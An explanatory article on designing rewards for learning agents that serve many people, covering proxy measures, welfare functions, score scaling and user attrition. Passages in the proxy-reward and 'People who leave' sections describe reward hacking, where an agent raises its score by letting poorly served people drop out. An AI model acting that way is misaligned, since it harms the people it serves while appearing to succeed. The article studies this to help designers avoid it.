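# Specifying reward for learned agents that optimise aggregate outcomes across many people

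## Agents rewarded for how a group fares

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores what followed), and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards in future. In many familiar uses the reward concerns a single task, such as winning a game, but it can also depend on how a whole population is doing, as when a program sets taxes in a simulated economy, times the lights at a junction, or decides which patients a nurse phones. Specifying the reward for such a program means turning a brief like "serve these people well" into a number that training can use. The training methods come from computer science, but much of the thinking about what to reward comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies when one state of a society is better than another.

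### A helpline with ten calls a week

Suppose a health charity sends recorded advice by phone to 100 enrolled people, some of whom stop listening over the months. A health worker has time to call ten of them each week, either to win back people who have stopped or to keep others from stopping. The charity trains an agent, meaning a program that acts, to choose the ten so that more people stay in contact.

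Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, and its parts have standard names. The *state* is the situation at the start of a week, meaning who listened last week and who did not, perhaps with each person's age or preferred hour for calls. An *action* is what the agent does in response, which here is to choose a list of ten names. The *policy* is the rule that leads from each state to an action, and training changes the policy. The state then changes, partly by chance, because people may listen or not whatever the health worker does. The agent receives a *reward* for that week, such as 63 if 63 people are in contact. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which includes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function that returns a single number, and a discount factor "that represents the value of time".

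Small as it is, the helpline is already too big for anyone to write the policy out by hand. If each person is either in contact or not, the number of possible states has 31 digits, and there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten names out of 100. (One common shortcut, the restless bandit, treats each person as a small separate process and links them only through the weekly limit on calls.)

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

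G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first week's reward, R₂ is the second week's, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a contact seven weeks later counts for about half as much; at γ = 0.99, the weight takes 69 weeks to halve. Because rewards depend partly on chance, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return across the ways events could unfold.

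The designer's choice of discount factor, γ, can change who gets a call. Suppose the health worker has one call left this week. Asha has stopped listening, and a call would bring her back for this week only. Ben is still listening but will stop for good next week unless he gets a call, which would keep him listening for ten more weeks. Calling Asha adds 1 to the return. Calling Ben adds nothing this week and γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰ over the following ten weeks. That sum is about 5.9 at γ = 0.9, so the call goes to Ben. At γ = 0.5 it is just under 1, so the call narrowly goes to Asha.

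### A total, or an entry for each person

A reward of 63 doesn't show which 63 people were counted. A *vector reward* keeps that information by giving the agent a list with one entry for each person or group instead of a single number. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this setup, with one policy and n people who each have a separate reward function, so the same policy can be good for one person and poor for another.

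Suppose that 80 of the helpline's 100 people have their own phone and 20 share one with relatives. Under one policy, 60 of the 80 and 5 of the 20 are in contact in a typical week. Under a second policy, the figures are 52 and 12. The single reward is 65 for the first policy and 64 for the second, so training favours the first. The vector reward, (60, 5) against (52, 12), shows that the first policy gains one contact overall but keeps only 25 per cent of the people who share a phone in touch, compared with 60 per cent under the second.

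A helpline can run only one policy at a time, and the vector doesn't determine which, because neither policy is better for both groups. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point about automatic systems generally. There may be an enormous number of policies that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, and not all of them are necessarily fair. So designers still end up combining the rewards into one number, using a formula that economists call a welfare function. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the agent as a "welfare maximizer" over its users. Starting with a vector is useful because it requires somebody to write the formula down.

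Weng also tested the idea on a simulated road junction with eight lanes. One controller learned to minimise the average wait over all lanes, and another learned from a formula that gave the most weight to the lanes faring worst. The second controller spread the waiting much more evenly, but raised the average wait by 1.5 per cent, from 420.72 time steps to 427.05. These preliminary results are averages over 20 runs at a single simulated junction, so we cannot infer from them how much evenness would worsen the average elsewhere. The average could worsen a good deal more where some people are far harder to help than others.

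### What designers want and what they can measure

The charity runs its helpline to make the people who listen to its recordings healthier. This is the *intended objective*, the goal that the designers want served whether or not they can measure it. Health is slow and expensive to observe, but the phone system logs listening every week at no extra cost, so the logs supply the *proxy reward*, the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal during training. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe a real programme of this sort for mothers in India in *Decisions and Deployment*. They call listening a "strong proxy", but their "ultimate metric" is whether mothers act on what they hear.

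Even the proxy can be defined in more than one way. In the system that Verma and colleagues describe, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a mother who listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in a week, and 0 otherwise. An earlier design, in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), applied a threshold of one half to the engagement ratio over the previous month's calls and gave a reward of +1 or −1. A mother who listens every second week would change state weekly on the newer measure but might hardly change at all on the older one, so the two agents would classify different mothers as disengaging.

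Changing a silent mother's score from −1 to 0 matters less, unless mothers can leave the list. While the list stays fixed, the change only rescales everyone's score, and the best policy remains the same. But if mothers score nothing after leaving, the total rises whenever a silent mother leaves under the older scheme, but not under the newer one. An agent with any influence over who stays enrolled would then have a reason under the older scheme to let silent mothers leave. Scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the intended objective is called reward hacking.

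### From a brief to a training signal

A designer has to make at least five decisions to turn "serve this group well" into a number. The table shows the choices made for the helpline beside others that the same brief would allow.

| Decision | The helpline's answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The 100 enrolled people | Their children too, or neighbours who have no phone and never enrolled |
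| What to measure | Whether a person listened this week | A health check every three months |
| How to combine it | Add up the contacts | Give more weight to the group with the fewest contacts |
| Over what time | Weekly rewards, with γ = 0.9 | Equal weight for every week of a one-year programme |
| Under which limits | Ten calls a week | Ten calls a week, at least three of them to people who share a phone |

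The first three rows correspond to what Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum was writing about machines that follow the combined ethical views of society, so standing there means whose *views* count, not whose outcomes. The central argument still applies. Designers must make these decisions at the start, because any process that could make them later already depends on how somebody set it up. Baum compares this to the right to vote, which women in the United States and elsewhere first got when men voted to give it to them. The charity could poll people on who should get the calls, and that might well be an improvement, but it would first have to decide whom to poll.

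Helplines are one of several settings in which an agent's decisions affect many people. In public health, an agent divides scarce calls, visits or treatments among patients. In tax simulation, a planner sets tax rates in a model economy and receives a reward that depends on how the simulated households fare. A traffic controller balances waiting time in one lane against waiting time in another. A content-ranking system decides which posts users see, often with their clicks or viewing time as the reward, although the posts may also affect people who never open the site. Chatbot developers train their models on the pooled ratings of many people, who do not all want the same kind of answer.

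### Why a group is different from a single user

An assistant that works for one person also makes trade-offs. An app that reminds someone to take their pills must balance nagging against missed doses, but the same person is affected by both and can turn the reminders down if the balance is wrong. When the helpline's agent puts Ben on the list, Ben benefits and whoever would have been chosen next misses out, and neither of them can correct the balance for both.

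Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Their example is an invented developer, Mark, whose recommendation model maximises engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and the failure is one of direct alignment. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering may help with the first failure, but Korinek and Balwit look to governance for the second because it arises from a conflict between people's goals. In their view, a socially aligned system may still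 impose costs on outsiders, provided the balance of benefits and costs is one that society would choose.

Interests also conflict in everyday settings. Passengers in a self-driving car benefit when it drives faster, but slower driving saves energy and reduces pollution for everyone else. Baum cites a study that found energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed. If a car learned its driving style only from its passengers, that style would not reflect the interests of anyone outside the car.

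Any reward for a group sets how much each person's outcome counts relative to other people's, even if the reward looks neutral, as a count of contacts does. Suppose that a call keeps a person with their own phone in contact six times out of ten, and a person who shares a phone three times out of ten. An agent rewarded for the weekly total will call only people with their own phones, as long as enough of them need a call to use up the calls available. No one at the charity decided that people who share a phone should go without, but that is the result of giving every contact equal weight in the total. Leaving a group out of the sum gives its members' outcomes a weight of zero.

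Such choices may go unnoticed partly because of professional habit. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that economists put much of their effort into working out what the objective is, while engineers typically take it as given and ask whether they can compute the best policy. Taking the objective as given does little harm in backgammon, where the objective is to win. With chatbots the weighting is harder still to see, since nobody writes it down. Developers ask people to compare answers, fit a model that predicts their judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. If 70 of 100 raters prefer brisk answers, the other 30 prefer patient ones, and the model cannot tell the raters apart, brisk answers will score higher for everybody. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing how to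 combine people's judgements is itself a normative decision, and that relying on human feedback makes this decision less visible but does not remove it.

Korinek and Balwit propose something close to letting a designer leave open the cases where people disagree. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and a system counts as socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which people generally agree. This seems a reasonable test for a finished system, but it gives less help to someone writing a reward. A single-number return either ranks one policy above another or scores them as equal, so it settles how B compares with C whether or not the people affected have settled it.

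There is also no neutral procedure to fall back on. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) recounts results from Condorcet to the economist Kenneth Arrow and beyond, which show that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking breaks some very mild condition of reasonableness. Formulas based on measured outcomes, such as weeks in contact, use more information than rankings contain, so they can fall outside the strict terms of those theorems. But the designer then has to claim that one person's score is comparable with another's.

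## Whose outcomes count and how each is measured

Before a designer can compare people's scores, someone has to decide what a score records, and designers often settle for whichever measure they already have. A score might record a state, such as in contact or not, but then someone who heard 31 seconds of one message scores the same as someone who heard every message. Money is precise and usually already recorded in the accounts. A rating comes from the person concerned, but only if they answer. A health score would come closest to the charity's intended objective but would cost more.

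### When cost stands in for need

The standard example of a bad measure comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that helps hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing attention and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Although the program is a supervised predictor, which learns to forecast a number from past records rather than by trial and error, its developers had to choose what to measure, as anyone writing a reward does. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the program to predict next year's medical costs.

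The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. People who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses on record, but blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

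The program predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost forecasts understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that could not remove a bias in the quantity they were predicting. Using cost in this way was ordinary in the industry. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has" (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

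Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group under the last predictor accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent under the total-cost predictor, but included more of the illness. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 excess chronic conditions among Black patients at the same risk scores. An index that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

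The hospitals wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. A count of conditions is one of the better measures, but it doesn't test that assumption, and it gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when a predictor is trained on a poor measure of an outcome, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the outcome itself. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, including it improves forecasts of arrest and worsens forecasts of crime. In the hospital case,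 including distance from a clinic could do similar damage if patients who live farther away have lower spending and greater need. Extra information generally helps when the measure differs from the truth only by random noise, but designers who can't observe the truth have to argue that this is the case.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, tried to detect bad measures early by estimating how many examples a model needs to learn each group's records. They reasoned that a large gap between groups means the same label is being applied to different kinds of patient. In a sample of 1,024 patients, with high risk defined by total cost, the model needed about 1.4 times as many examples for one racial group as for the other. When high risk was defined by chronic conditions instead, they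 could not distinguish the gap from zero. This supports the 2019 diagnosis, although a measure that is equally poor for both groups could also pass the test.

Sometimes a more accurate forecast would do harm. *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) found that the formula behind payments in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, overpredicts annual spending on Black and Hispanic patients by $376 to $1,264. The article argues that payments for historically disadvantaged groups should exceed current spending, because payments that only match it risk locking in spending that is already too low.

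### What a sum takes for granted

Suppose the helpline has a good measure for each person and wants to add the scores. Asha and Ben rate the service from 0 to 10 under two policies. Asha gives the first policy 6 and the second 4, while Ben gives them 3 and 6. The totals are 9 and 10, so the second policy wins. Now suppose Asha's phone records her ratings out of 100, as 60 and 40. The totals become 63 and 46, and the first policy wins, although neither person's opinion of the policies has changed.

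Multiplying one person's scores by ten has the same effect on a sum as counting that person ten times. Nash welfare avoids this problem by multiplying people's scores together instead of adding them. Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change how outcomes rank by their sum, as long as the same people are counted. Accidental extra weight is easy to see when one person scores out of 10 and another out of 100, but much harder to see when both use the same scale and one of them never gives more than a 7.

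Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can put such scores on a common footing. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, Arrow held in 1951 that comparing utilities (numbers for how well off people are) between individuals "has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people can make such comparisons and add the results. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a precise condition. Scores are comparable if some change to the world adds the same amount to everyone's score, whatever the starting point:

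u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t, for every person

Here x is the situation, φₜ(x) is the same situation with t more units of some good, and u is a person's score. If an extra pound always added one point to everybody's score, the pound would be the common unit.

The same preferences may allow several units, and the choice of unit can change which policy has the highest total. Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who rank risky prospects by their expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, a sum of scores stretched to a common range, and the Nash product all amount to adding comparable scores in different units. Preferences alone don't determine which of these to use. A common unit also doesn't prove that a point feels the same to two people, and Caradonna and Raines expressly do not claim that it does.

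Designers who want to add scores must therefore choose a scale and defend it. These are the usual options and how each would affect the helpline.

| Normalisation | What it assumes | Effect on the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| None: add up weeks in contact | A week matters equally to everyone | Favours people whom a call easily keeps in contact |
| Set each person's worst attainable result to 0 and best to 1 | The gap between worst and best matters equally to everyone | A week counts three times as much for someone who can range from 1 to 3 weeks as for someone who can range from 2 to 8 |
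| Divide by how much each person's result usually varies | Typical ups and downs matter equally to everyone | Gives a very large weight to people whose contact hardly changes |
| Convert to what each person would pay | A pound matters equally to everyone | Gives richer people more weight |

If everyone's outcomes are stretched to the same range, someone who shares a phone and can manage only three weeks in ten gets a perfect 1 for those three weeks, so the score doesn't reflect the obstacle. Measuring outcomes in money also has a problem, because a pound can matter more to one person than to another. That is true even though money can change hands, a property that *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) attributes to prices but not to the utilities of voting outcomes. Economists sometimes measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is now.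 Caradonna and Raines construct a case in which two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but adding up these incomes ranks the reforms in the opposite order from adding up comparable scores.

The choice of scale also matters when designers average people's priorities. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then takes the mean, and notes that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and waiting time. The average gives survival 3 times the weight of waiting time if each stakeholder's weights add up to 1, but only about 2.4 times if their squares do.

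### People who leave

Even a perfectly comparable score can mislead if people drop out of the calculation. If 80 people rate a service 8 and 20 rate it 3, the average is 7. If the 20 then leave, the average rises to 8, although nobody's rating has improved.

| | Total | Mean of those present | Mean over the original 100, leavers counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 700 | 7 | 7 |
| After | 640 | 8 | 6.4 |

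The mean outcome among those still present has risen by one point, although the service has not improved for anyone. An agent rewarded on this mean can increase its reward by losing the people it serves worst.

With fixed membership, the total and the mean rank policies in the same order, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of people. Once membership can change, the total can favour signing up people who rate the service poorly. Adding 100 people who would rate it 1 raises the total from 700 to 800 but lowers the mean from 7 to 4. The total also depends on where zero lies, as with the helpline's older scheme, which scored silent mothers at −1. If designers subtract 5 from every rating so that a middling experience scores 0, the 80 people score 3 each and the 20 score −2 each, so the total rises from 200 to 240 when the 20 leave.

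Keeping the original 100 people in the denominator removes the reward for losing people, provided that those who leave get a low enough score. Scoring them 0 assumes that people without the service are as badly off as the scale allows. If the 20 who left had switched to something they would rate 5, the mean over the original 100 would be 7.4, and leaving would have been good for them. A formula can't determine how well off they are, so the designers would need to contact at least a sample of them. The designers would also need a rule for newcomers, who aren't among the original 100.

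### How average error drives a minority away

An agent doesn't need any plan to shed people for this to happen. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied predictors, such as speech recognisers, whose developers retrain them in rounds on data from current users. Training minimises average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Its members get worse predictions and more of them leave, which gives the group even less influence in the next round. The expected size of group k follows

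new λₖ = λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where λₖ is its current size, Rₖ is its average error, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, but the system must give everyone the same answer. The error, R, is the squared distance from the right answer. When the groups are equal in size, the best answer on average is 0 and both groups have an error of 1. If the split becomes 60 to 40, the best average answer moves to −0.2, and the errors become 0.64 for the larger group and 1.44 for the smaller. Under the example's retention rule, ν(R) = e⁻ᴿ, the larger group keeps 53 per cent of its members and the smaller keeps 24 per cent. Equal numbers of newcomers to each group slow the drift but don't stop it. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the even split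 is unstable, so a chance fluctuation is enough to start the drift.

If the developers knew who belonged to which group, they could minimise the error of the worst-served group directly. Online services often lack that information. Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the highest average error that any moderate reweighting of the users could produce:

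R_dro(θ; r) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)], over all mixes Q within distance r of the actual mix P

Here θ stands for the model's settings and ℓ(θ; Z) for its error on a user's query Z. The distance is the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If r is set to (1/α − 1)², the result is at least as high as the average error of any group that makes up a share α or more of the users. Reducing it therefore lowers an upper limit on the average error of every such group, without anyone having to identify the groups. For groups of at least 20 per cent of users, r is 16.

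In practice, training uses an equivalent form that ignores errors below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 1, an error of 0.8 adds nothing, 1.5 adds 0.25 and 2 adds 1, so the worst-served users contribute the most to the training loss. Someone still has to choose α, the size of the smallest group to protect.

In a simulation with two groups that both started with accurate predictions, ordinary training became unstable, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust version kept accuracy at about 80 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline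 for the other tweets. These figures come from simulated dynamics based on a single session per worker, and "retention" was based on whether workers said they would keep using the system, so the study did not observe real users leaving over time.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the users with high errors may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination, so they consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions. They also acknowledge that an attacker who submits strange data can look just like a badly served minority.

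More recent work treats the user population as partly determined by the system. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) analyses which groups survive in the long run, assuming that the groups do not overlap and that nothing external prevents one from dying out. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), two groups start at nearly equal size and users who get no recommendations leave; the remaining users then influence who joins, which widens the imbalance. *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves a more hopeful result, that a retrained recommender keeps both groups if their typical features stay different enough for it to tell them apart. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It suggests why the example with a single answer for everyone is so harsh, since a system that can recognise two groups may be able to serve both.

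In these models, how well the system serves people affects whether they stay, but real departures can have other causes. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) examined Reddit discussions and attributed the visible changes in polarisation to who remained, not to people changing their minds. In its data, 70.5 per cent of users appeared in only one period. After accounting for how much users posted and how many people they interacted with, it found that the polarity of their views had no effect on whether they returned. Average satisfaction could also rise because of who remains, so designers should compare the same people at the start and end of the period before crediting the agent.

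## Combining many people's outcomes into one number

Once the charity has decided whose outcomes count and on what scale, it still has to choose a welfare function to combine them. Suppose it is comparing three policies by the average number of weeks, out of ten, that Asha and Ben would each stay in contact. Policy A gives Asha 9 weeks and Ben 1, written (9, 1). Policy B gives (5, 4) and policy C gives (4.2, 4.2). If the charity switches from A to B, Asha loses four weeks and Ben gains three. If it switches from B to C, Asha loses 0.8 of a week and Ben gains 0.2.

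### Sums, products and minimums

*Utilitarian welfare* is the sum or mean of the outcomes. *Nash welfare* is their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n outcomes. *Egalitarian welfare* is the lowest outcome. A different policy maximises each of these functions.

| Policy | Asha and Ben | Utilitarian (mean) | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1 | 5 (highest) | 3 | 1 |
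| B | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 4.47 (highest) | 4 |
| C | 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 (highest) |

All three belong to one family, the generalised p-means:

Wₚ(x) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the people's outcomes and p is a number no greater than 1. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity.

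Lowering p gives more weight to people who are doing badly. Under policy A, a small improvement for Ben counts the same as an equal improvement for Asha when p = 1, nine times as much when p = 0, and 81 times as much when p = −1.

### Weights that depend on rank

*Generalised Gini welfare* sorts the outcomes from worst to best before weighting them:

G(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

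Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest outcome and x₍ₙ₎ the highest. With a weight of two thirds on the worse-off person and one third on the better-off person, policy A scores 3.67, B 4.33 and C 4.2, so B wins. A wins when the worse-off person's weight is below 4/7, and C wins when it is above 0.8. The weights depend only on the order of the outcomes, so Ben's weight is the same whether he trails Asha by one week or by eight.

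*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) shows that different weights reproduce other formulas. Equal weights give utilitarian welfare, and putting all the weight on the lowest outcome gives egalitarian welfare. If each weight is far larger than the next, the result is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people first and the next worst-off only to break a tie.

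A third family suits designers who care about absolute gaps between people. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, use it alongside p-means and generalised Gini welfare, and name it after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Doubling everyone's outcome doubles a p-mean, whereas adding two weeks to everyone's outcome adds two to a Kolm function. (Tax simulations have used yet another formula, which multiplies equality by productivity.)

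The difference shows up if the charity also counts weeks before the new policy started. If Asha and Ben had each already been in contact for 12 weeks, the three policies give totals of (21, 13), (17, 16) and (16.2, 16.2). Nash welfare is now highest under A, because 21 × 13 is 273 and 17 × 16 is 272. A Kolm function would rank the policies as it did before. So anyone who uses Nash welfare needs a reason for their choice of zero point.

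### Properties that separate the formulas

Economists usually choose between welfare functions by stating the properties a good one should have. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* lists several. *Monotonicity* requires welfare to rise if someone gains and nobody loses. *Symmetry* requires welfare to stay the same if two people swap outcomes. The *Pigou–Dalton principle* requires welfare to rise when a better-off person gives some of their outcome to a worse-off person, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. *Scale invariance* requires the best policy to stay the same if one person's scores are all multiplied by a positive number.

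| Welfare function | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Pigou–Dalton | Scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nash, with every outcome above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian (the plain minimum) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Generalised Gini, with positive weights that fall at every rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The sum fails the Pigou–Dalton test because a transfer leaves it unchanged. The minimum fails two tests because it depends only on the worst-off person. Extra weeks for Asha don't raise it while Ben has fewer, and neither does a transfer between two people who both have more than Ben. Leximin passes both tests. Nash welfare needs the condition about zero because one person with no contact makes the whole product zero, whatever happens to the others.

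A change of scale can distort the minimum and generalised Gini welfare, just as it distorted the sum when Asha's ratings were out of 100. If the charity records Ben's contact on a scale ten times larger than Asha's, the outcomes under A, B and C become (9, 10), (5, 40) and (4.2, 42). The minimum is then highest under A instead of C, and generalised Gini welfare with weights of two thirds and one third is highest under C instead of B.

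*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues for Nash welfare from four axioms. Two are monotonicity and symmetry, which it calls Pareto optimality and anonymity. The third, continuity, requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two has exactly the same welfare as the middle one. The fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each person's expected returns under them. For A and B, the ratios are 9 to 5 for Asha and 1 to 4 for Ben. If at least four actions are available in every state, any measure that satisfies all four axioms must rank policies exactly as Nash welfare does.

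The ratio axiom narrows the choice of function the most. Multiplying Ben's scores by ten leaves his ratio at 1 to 4, so any function that satisfies the axiom must be scale invariant, which rules out the minimum and generalised Gini welfare. The axiom is attractive if nobody can say how Asha's scores compare with Ben's. If the scores are comparable, it discards information, because it treats a rise from one day of good health to two as equal to a rise from one year to two. A charity that has found a common scale may have good reason to reject it.

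*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* also proves that, for n people, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each person at least 1/n of the return they would get under the policy with the highest minimum. This guarantees each person half of that return when there are two people, but only one hundredth when there are 100, and the proof shows that no better general guarantee is possible.

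Nash welfare may also be harder to learn. The paper measures *regret*, the total welfare lost while an agent is still learning how its actions work. It finds that worst-case regret grows exponentially with the number of people for Nash welfare, but not for the other two functions. Much of this growth comes from measuring Nash welfare as the raw product of everyone's returns, because the largest possible product also grows exponentially.

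### Why new weights may not fix a sum

A designer who dislikes the result of a plain sum might give Ben more weight. Weights of 0.3 for Asha and 0.7 for Ben work for the three helpline policies, because B then has the highest weighted sum. But the designer has to know in advance that Ben is the one who needs help, and in some problems no weights will give the preferred policy the highest sum.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. The taxi starts in the first neighbourhood and has three time steps before it must recharge. A ride within either neighbourhood takes one step, as does driving between them. The taxi can give three rides in the first neighbourhood, drive to the second and give two there, or give one ride in each, so the possible returns are (3, 0), (0, 2) and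 (1, 1).

Suppose the first neighbourhood has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w. The weighted sums are 3w for (3, 0), 2 − 2w for (0, 2), and 1 for (1, 1). No weight makes (1, 1) the best option, because w would have to be at most 1/3 for it to match (3, 0) and at least 1/2 for it to match (0, 2). At w = 0.4, for example, the two extremes tie at 1.2, above the balanced option. Nash welfare selects the balanced option because the other two products are zero.

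Adjusting the weights can therefore make an agent neglect a different group instead of fixing the neglect. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the hypothetical example of a delivery company whose agent increases total deliveries, but customers in some places complain of worse service. The engineers raise the reward for serving those places, and the agent then neglects others. With generalised Gini welfare, the engineers don't need to name the neglected group in advance, because the largest weight goes to whoever is worst off at the time.

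### Harsanyi's case for a sum

So far the sum looks like the crude option, but John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives a serious argument for it. The theorem concerns *prospects*, which are choices whose results depend partly on chance, and it makes two assumptions. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, the average utility over the possible results, and so does the group. And if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the group is indifferent too, a condition called Pareto indifference. As Mongin (1994) states the conclusion, the group's utility u must then take the form

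u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are constants. In other words, it must be a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so it leaves the problem of comparing people's scores where it was. The weights can even be negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers to leave that possibility open, so that a group can count a sociopath's wishes against an option. A stronger condition, which requires the group to prefer a prospect if someone prefers it and nobody objects, makes all the weights positive.

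A coin toss shows how Nash welfare conflicts with the theorem. Suppose Asha and Ben each value a prospect at its average number of weeks. Heads gives (9, 1) and tails gives (1, 9), so each expects 5 weeks and is indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5). The group should then be indifferent too. The sum is 10 in every case, but Nash welfare is 3 whichever way the coin lands and 5 for the certain outcome.

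One could instead apply Nash welfare to the expected weeks, which gives the toss a score of 5. That restores Pareto indifference but breaks the other assumption, because the group now values the toss above both of its possible results. Nobody who maximises expected utility would do that. (The choice between averaging welfare over results and applying the formula to average results comes up whenever an agent faces chance.)

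Some philosophers and economists would give up one of the assumptions. Greaves lists the main objections in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Expected utility may be a sound rule for one person but a poor one for judging what is better for a group. For instance, a group might reasonably value a coin toss because it gives Asha and Ben an equal chance. People who think equality matters in itself can also reject the agreement condition, because two people may be indifferent between prospects that lead to very different amounts of inequality.

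A designer who accepts both assumptions can still prefer B to A by giving each person's utility diminishing returns. Suppose utility is the logarithm of weeks in contact, so going from one week to two is worth as much as going from four to eight. Adding up the logarithms ranks outcomes that involve no chance as Nash welfare does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The conflict over the coin toss also disappears. Someone with this utility values an even chance of 9 weeks or 1 week the same as a guaranteed 3 weeks, and 3 is the Nash welfare of each result of the toss. Pitis makes the general point that if the individual and group values both obey expected-utility theory, any further transformation between them must be linear.

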